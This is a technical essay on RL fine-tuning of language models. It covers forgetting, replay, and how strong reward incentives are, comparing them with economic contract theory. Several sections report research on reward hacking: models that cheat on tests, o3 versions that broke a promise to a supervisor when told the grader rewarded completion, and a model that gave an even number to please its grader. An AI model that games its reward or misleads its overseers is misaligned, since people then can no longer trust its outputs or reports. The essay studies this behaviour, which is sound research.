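Developers often call the loss of skills during training on human preferences the alignment tax. To reduce it in its first Qwen chat models in 2023, Alibaba added a pretraining gradient to PPO and used far more pretraining data than PPO data. The policy failed to learn the responses that the reward model scored highly when the gradient's coefficient was too large, and the tax barely fell when it was too small. Outside code and mathematics, a KL penalty with β = 0.04 was enough to preserve skills such as reading comprehension, whereas a KL penalty was not enough in OpenAI's experiments.

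PPO training for InternLM2, a Chinese model from 2024, used a coefficient of 0.5 on the pretraining loss and about half as much pretraining data as PPO data. OpenAI used about sixteen times as much pretraining data relative to its reinforcement data. The seven-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 scored 63.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before reinforcement fine-tuning and 63.7% after.

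In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeatedly applied best-of-n sampling to a three-billion-parameter model and trained it on the highest-reward answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined. Stopping early, penalizing changes in the parameters, and training with LoRA all reduced this forgetting but also lowered the reward.

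Lin and colleagues got the best compromise by averaging the model's parameters from before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. They also tried replaying pretraining data, using up to four times as much of it as reinforcement data. Replay did worse than averaging on two of three groups of tests, perhaps because the sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Averaging also moves the policy back toward its starting point on the training prompts, so it reduces optimization strength there in a way that replay does not.

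### Is the help still needed?

Two later studies suggest that reinforcement fine-tuning on checkable tasks often causes little forgetting even without pretraining data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They compared GRPO, using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, with supervised training on the same prompts. Across dozens of runs with different settings, GRPO improved the new skill and left the average over six unrelated tests almost unchanged. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new task, but the model lost older skills.

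*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models with one to eight billion parameters. The table shows the results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task, and "drop" is the average decline on the other tasks. The supervised runs used answers from a larger Llama model.

| Trained task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
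|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Both groups attribute the difference to training on the model's own answers. The model already gives these answers some probability, so reinforcing them requires a smaller change than imitating another model's text. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and saw about the same forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

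The two groups disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, swapping the policy and the reference model in the usual formula. In a small network that classified images of digits and clothing, a curve predicting forgetting from this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of parameter change explained at most 58%. In language models, the curve explained 71%.

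Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across models, methods and tasks, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation. In one GRPO run on arithmetic puzzles, the KL reached 70.6 with no loss on other tasks. A different model lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 after supervised training on its own initial answers. The analysis pooled tasks with very different typical KL values and fitted a straight line to them, which may partly explain the low correlation. A KL threshold from one task is therefore a poor guide to forgetting on another.

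These results are consistent with the large losses OpenAI saw. InstructGPT learned from a reward model on open-ended requests, whereas the later runs mostly used tasks with checkable answers and started from models that could already do part of the work. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target behavior was far from anything the model already did.

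### Large losses behind a flat average

A stable average can hide the loss of a particular skill. If one score falls by 67% and nine others rise by 7.4%, the average change is about zero. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues reported losses of this kind in *CFA* (November 2026). They trained Qwen models that process both images and text, with two, four and eight billion parameters, on one new type of task at a time. The score on a test of counting objects in pictures fell by up to 67%, while science and reasoning scores improved in the same runs.

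They propose reporting the average change over the k tests with the worst changes, for every k from one to the total number of tests. At k = 1 this is the worst change on any single test, and at the largest k it is the average over all tests.

The proposed remedy, content-free anchoring, needs no pretraining text. Before training, the reference model processes sequences of 2,048 random tokens, and the program stores a summary of its next-token predictions. During training, a penalty grows as the policy's predictions on the same sequences move away from the stored ones. The comparison uses embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent tokens, so replacing a word with a close synonym adds little to the penalty.

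With this method, the largest drop on any test ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across the nine combinations of training task and model size. Every other method compared, including GRPO with a KL penalty, caused a drop of at least 36% on at least one test. With enough sequences, random tokens worked at least as well as a curated set of real examples.

That result fits the curvature account better than the idea that pretraining text works by reminding the model of particular facts or skills, because random sequences can also reveal which directions in parameter space change the model's predictions. However, Kumar and colleagues prove that random sequences can't prevent interference with skills closely related to the new task. Preventing that interference depends on the content of the examples.

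The more optimistic studies may have found less forgetting partly because their models were already familiar with the new task. Kumar and colleagues trained a small network to recognize clothing, then used GRPO to teach it to tell even digits from odd ones. Its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. Shenfeld and colleagues used nearly the same tasks, but their network had already seen some of the digits in pretraining, and reinforcement learning damaged its older skill much more slowly. Kumar and colleagues also found little forgetting in the four text-only models they tested, so the 67% figure shouldn't be taken as typical of language models.

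### Does pretraining data prevent reward hacking?

The pretraining term may do nothing to prevent reward hacking on the training prompts. In the example of the prompt with three possible answers, suppose the policy has a separate score for each answer. The probability it assigns to ordinary text doesn't depend on those scores, so it ends with the same share of exploits however large γ is.

A real network shares parameters between prompts, so the pretraining term has some indirect influence on responses to fine-tuning prompts. It should counteract exploits that spoil the model's writing in general, such as garbled or repetitive text that a reward model scores highly. It should be less effective against fluent code that cheats on tests, because a model can confine such code to prompts that mention tests and predict everything else as well as before.

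OpenAI came closest to testing whether pretraining data keeps the policy from exploiting the reward model when it varied the KL coefficient, β, with pretraining data mixed in. Human ratings were best at a β of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. The poor ratings at β = 0 suggest that pretraining data alone was not enough to prevent exploitation, but the ratings measured overall quality, which could have been low for other reasons. OpenAI did not run a direct test, which would vary the weight on the pretraining loss, γ, on a task with a known loophole and count the exploits.

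### Replaying the model's own successes

A model can also forget how to solve the prompts it is training on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, November 2026) traces this to the way the model shapes its own training data. Even when the set of prompts is fixed, only those the model answers sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly affect the update, and these change as the model learns. A skill can decline while the model learns from other prompts. If the model stops answering a prompt correctly altogether, it has no correct answers from which to relearn.

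To isolate the effect of order, they collected the successful answers from GRPO runs. With ordinary supervised training, they then trained one model on these answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. They repeated this in six combinations of model and task, covering logic puzzles, mathematics and programming. For each test prompt, they measured how far the final success rate had fallen below the best rate reached during training.

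The original order caused more of this unrecovered loss than shuffling did in all six cases. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model on programming, the loss was 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. This model solved 71.2% of problems at least once in 64 attempts with the original order and 77.6% with shuffling. Average accuracy was lower with the original order in four of the six cases, but on logic puzzles it was higher, at 51.0% against 47.9%.

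A trainer can't shuffle answers that the policy has yet to write, so Shen and colleagues turned to replay. They stored earlier successes and added a term that raises the log-probability of a sample of them at every update:

training objective + λ · average log-probability of stored successes.

In the supervised experiments, with λ = 1 and equal numbers of old and new answers, replay reduced the unrecovered loss in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts also rose in every case, by 0.7 to 7.2 points. Average accuracy rose in three cases and fell in the other three. Adding replay to reinforcement fine-tuning reduced forgetting and kept final accuracy about the same or improved it.

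Unlike pretraining text, these stored answers directly affect how the policy answers the training prompts, so they could either slow reward hacking or make it harder to reverse. On the example prompt, about 95% of the reference model's rewarded answers are good, and replaying answers from early in training might keep good answers common. Once the policy starts exploiting the tests, exploits also accumulate in the store, because the program uses only the proxy reward to identify successes.

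## Is training on a reward always a high-powered incentive?

Economists call an incentive high-powered when pay depends steeply on a measured result, as it does for a salesperson on commission. Training on a reward acts like an extreme form of this when no other term in the objective counteracts the reward. A KL penalty or another term of fixed size can make the incentive much weaker, so its strength depends on how the trainer sets up the run.

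### Why employers often pay a fixed wage

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage when economic theory seemed to recommend bonuses. In their model, a worker receives a fixed amount plus s times a measured result, where s is the bonus rate. In the simplest case, the result is the worker's effort e plus random noise with variance σ², and the effort costs the worker k·e²/2. The curvature k is how fast the cost of an extra unit of effort rises as effort increases.

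The worker adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it pays. That unit costs k·e and pays s, so e = s/k. Noise makes the pay unpredictable, and a worker who dislikes risk values it at r·s²·σ²/2 less than its average, where r measures risk aversion. The employer has to make up for this in the fixed part of the wage. If each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, the two of them together gain

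s/k − s²/(2k) − r·s²·σ²/2,

which is the value of the work minus the costs of effort and risk. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best bonus rate:

s = 1/(1 + r·k·σ²).

Without noise, the best rate s is 1, so the worker receives the full value of each unit. With r = 2 and k = 1, the best rate is 0.5 at a noise variance of 0.5, and 0.2 at a variance of 2. Doubling k at a variance of 0.5 lowers the rate from 0.5 to 0.33, because a given bonus then produces less effort but exposes the worker to the same risk.

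Unmeasured work is another reason for a low bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of teachers, whose students' test scores measure basic skills but not curiosity or reasoning. Suppose both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit, the test has no noise, and each extra unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of unmeasured teaching. The best bonus rate is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the unmeasured teaching is worth 3 per unit, the best rate is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the school should penalize high scores.

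The most extreme case is a builder who can divide attention freely between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and careful work, which the customer can't. Even the smallest bonus for finishing on time moves all of the builder's attention to that goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if careful work is essential, a fixed wage is best, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. In their model, the builder still works for a fixed wage because people don't mind working up to a point.

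### When effort and gaming both respond to the bonus

A worker may also be able to raise the measured result without doing anything useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the waste from such manipulation can replace noise in their model. Suppose the measured result is effort plus gaming, effort costs e²/2, and gaming costs g². A worker paid s per unit of measured result then chooses e = s and g = s/2. Gaming produces nothing of value, so the total gain is s − s²/2 − s²/4.

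| Bonus rate | Effort | Gaming | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The best rate is two thirds. More generally, if gaming costs m·g²/2, the best rate is 1/(1 + k/m), so the bonus should be lower when the measure is easier to game. This is the earlier formula with 1/m in place of r·σ².

In this table, gaming is half as large as effort at every rate. But many people do some honest work without a bonus. If this worker does one unit for the fixed wage alone, effort becomes 1 + s, and gaming makes up 20% of the measured result at a rate of 1 but 4% at a rate of 0.1. Cutting the bonus then reduces gaming's share of the measured result as well as its amount.

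Cutting the bonus works because the costs of effort and gaming stay the same. The worker's behavior depends on the ratio s/k. If every cost fell to a tenth along with the bonus, effort would be 0.1·s/(0.1·k), which is still s/k, and the worker would behave as before.

### What does it cost the policy to change?

If advantages are normalized and the objective has no other term, nothing in fine-tuning corresponds to k, the worker's cost of effort. The objective doesn't penalize hard solutions more than easy ones unless the reward includes such a penalty. Multiplying all rewards by c then resembles scaling a worker's bonus and cost of effort by the same factor, which leaves the worker's effort unchanged.

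A KL penalty can supply the missing cost. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the coefficient β determines how much reward justifies a given departure from the reference model. The reward enters the exponential formula for the endpoint only through c·r/β, which has the same form as s/k. The comparison fails for the original GRPO, which cancels c before the penalty applies.

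Even where the penalty works, it depends on how often the reference model wrote an answer, not on effort. On the prompt with three possible answers, the penalty is larger for always writing the exploit than for always writing the good answer, but only because the reference model wrote exploits less often.

An entropy bonus and a pretraining term also have a fixed size, but they penalize lost variety and worse prediction of ordinary text, not effort. A limit on the number of updates adds no penalty. It is more like ending a salesperson's contract after a week on full commission, because each update pushes the model as hard as it would without the limit.

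Noise has a different role in fine-tuning, because the trainer doesn't have to compensate the policy for risk. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes a noisy reward weaker automatically. Suppose two answers are equally likely, their rewards differ by d, and random scoring errors have a standard deviation of ν. In a large group, their average advantages differ by

d / √(d²/4 + ν²).

For d = 0.2, this is 2 without noise and about 0.2 when ν is 1. An employer has to lower the bonus when the measure is noisy, but here the noise weakens the optimization pressure automatically. This doesn't help against an exploit that reliably earns a high score.

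In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the power of the incentive as the designer's choice. They describe alignment as a game in which the designer picks a reward and the policy then settles at its best response under a KL penalty with weight β. They call 1/β the reward strength. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, training on the user's own values raises the neutral share only to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

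They cap the reward at a maximum B to limit reward hacking, and prove that the KL divergence can then grow at most in proportion to B/β. Under that cap, the best reward gives B to every answer whose value is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The method assumes that the learned reward reflects what the user values, and can backfire when that assumption is wrong. On the example prompt with B = 1 and β = 0.1, treating the proxy reward as the user's value puts the threshold at about 0.996. Only the exploit then gets a nonzero reward, and its final share is 99.6%, compared with 28% under the original rewards. The cap and β are the same in both cases, so the spacing of rewards below the cap also matters.

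### Is the incentive as strong as it could be?

On one view, reward training is always maximally high-powered, because any consistent difference in score keeps shifting the model toward higher-scoring answers for as long as training runs. The argument from Korbak and colleagues supports this for training without a KL penalty. Any probability on lower-scoring answers then reduces the expected reward, so training pushes the model to produce only the highest-scoring ones. This would happen even if the reward were perfect and the model tried every possible text.

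The size of the reward difference may not matter either. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so with only two answers, a difference of 0.002 gives the better answer the same advantage as a difference of 0.2, ignoring the constant δ. A worker might decide that a bonus of 0.002 isn't worth the effort, but the normalized update has no such threshold.

The builder in the 1991 model responds in much the same way. When measured and unmeasured work take the same effort, even the smallest bonus moves all of the builder's effort to the measured work. Similarly, without a penalty, the policy loses nothing by shifting to either the exploit or the good answer. The remedy for the builder is a fixed wage rather than a smaller bonus. The counterpart in fine-tuning is giving every answer to a prompt the same reward. All the advantages are then zero, so the trainer might as well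 leave that prompt out. This is drastic, but it may be right for tasks where the check is easy to fool and the exploit is already common.

The opposing view is that the trainer sets the power of the incentive, which is finite in every real run. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that training doesn't optimize real models arbitrarily hard. They think many current models finish training without some of the hacks the reward would favor, because the models never tried them. For example, an exploit with a probability of one in a million per rollout has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 51,200 rollouts, the number in the run by Wong, Engels and Nanda. The policy gradient can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has written it, whereas a commission can lead a worker to think of a trick before trying it.

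A finite incentive can still be very strong, as the rapid spread of hacking in that run showed. In runs without a penalty, the trainer also does not fully control the incentive's power, since runs with identical settings began hacking at different times.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the first describes where unrestrained training leads and the second describes how far a run gets. The first view is not always true, because when a KL penalty keeps its size relative to the reward, even unlimited training can end at a policy that often produces lower-scoring responses. On the example prompt with β = 0.2, unlimited training would still leave exploits at 12%. For normalized training without a penalty, the first view is close to correct, and the trainer's main protection is to stop in time.

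### Does the model have to seek the reward?

A bonus changes what people do because they know about it in advance. In fine-tuning, the update comes after the model answers, and the model need not know that a reward exists. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people therefore misunderstand what reward does. Reward reinforces whatever computation produced the rewarded behavior, but this does not by itself make the model value reward.

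Turner describes a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is probably processing information about the trash as it does this, so training strengthens its habits of recognizing trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never reinforced a plan to obtain reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

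Turner argues that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce models that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies high reward during training. If a robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most people don't make it their main aim.

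The argument is sound within its scope, but it doesn't weaken the case that reward training can be high-powered. Optimization strength concerns which answers the policy gives, and reinforcement can make an exploit more common whether or not anything in the model represents the reward. Likewise, the contract model's predictions depend on how behavior responds to the bonus.

Whether a model seeks reward does matter in situations that did not occur in training. A model with reinforced habits would keep them until further training, while a model that acts on beliefs about its grader could change its behavior as soon as those beliefs changed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented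 documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to require it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
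|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version responded much as a worker might to a new contract. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. The gap between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone. Both sets of documents made the early version break promises less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

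Training on reward hacking can increase this sensitivity. In a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, the average shift toward the grader's supposed preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. Højmark and colleagues' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller increase for Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have learned the hacking less thoroughly.

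These results don't settle whether the models value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition is broader than Turner's because it includes models that please the grader for some other purpose. One selected transcript comes close to Turner's definition. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

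Turner's essay doesn't rule out this outcome, because it doesn't analyze reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which has already been trained on text about rewards and graders. Such a model may reason about its grader from the start, and training can then reinforce that reasoning whenever it leads to a high score. This would also weaken one of the limits on real runs, because a model that can work out what a grader rewards may find an exploit without first stumbling on it.

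### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that mistakes in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, for many of the same reasons that contracts between people are usually incomplete. Designers can't foresee every situation, and some of what they care about is too expensive or difficult to specify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can use the kinds of laws and shared customs that fill many of the gaps in human contracts. They also point out that a worker already has personal interests, whereas designers choose an AI system's goal. A conflict arises when the stated reward differs from what the designers wanted.

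Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further and present reward hacking as a mathematical necessity. Their main result rests on four axioms:

- the quality of an output has at least two dimensions
- the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does
- the agent responds to the evaluation
- the agent has a limited budget of effort.

In their model, the agent divides its budget among the qualities according to weights. Let w be the value the designer places on a quality, ρ the reward for it, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. The weight is λ·ρ + (1 − λ)·w for a quality the evaluation covers and (1 − λ)·w for one it misses. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into a missed quality than the designer would want, and usually puts in less.

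The table shows this calculation for two qualities that the designer values equally, when only one is rewarded. Both w and ρ are 1, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal is to split effort equally between them.

| λ | Effort on the rewarded quality | Effort on the other | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |

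The distortion exists at every λ above zero, but it can be tiny. "Inevitable" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds.

The result also depends on an assumption that the axioms don't state. The proof's formula for the weights assumes that some qualities don't affect the score at all, which is often true in practice but doesn't follow from the evaluation being finite. For example, a single score that adds up every quality with the correct weights has only one dimension, so it satisfies the second axiom, but maximizing it maximizes what the designer values, without distortion.

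The same problem affects their argument about agents with many tools. Under a fifth axiom, pairs of tools create new qualities to check, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs matter, 10 tools give about 33 qualities and 100 tools give 2,575. A trainer who checks three qualities per tool would cover 92% of them with 10 tools and 12% with 100. But this calculation counts every quality equally, and a single test of the final result may reflect many of them at once.

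Wang and Huang allow the strength of the incentive, λ, to vary. They describe it as a property of the agent's behavior, not a bonus rate that the designer can set, and a researcher would estimate it by comparing what the agent does with and without evaluation. In fine-tuning, λ would presumably depend on the number of updates, the learning rate and any penalties, but Wang and Huang's model doesn't include the training process.

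Wang and Huang's formula implies that smaller rewards would help. At λ = 0.5, cutting ρ to a tenth changes the division of effort from 80% and 20% to 55% and 45%. The agent's own concern for quality, (1 − λ)·w, stays the same when the reward shrinks, so it plays the role that the cost of effort plays for a person. Wang and Huang don't draw this conclusion, and it wouldn't apply to training with normalized advantages, because normalization would cancel the cut before it reached the policy. They recommend evaluating more of the qualities that matter and training models to care about the rest, but they don't say how strong the reward should be.
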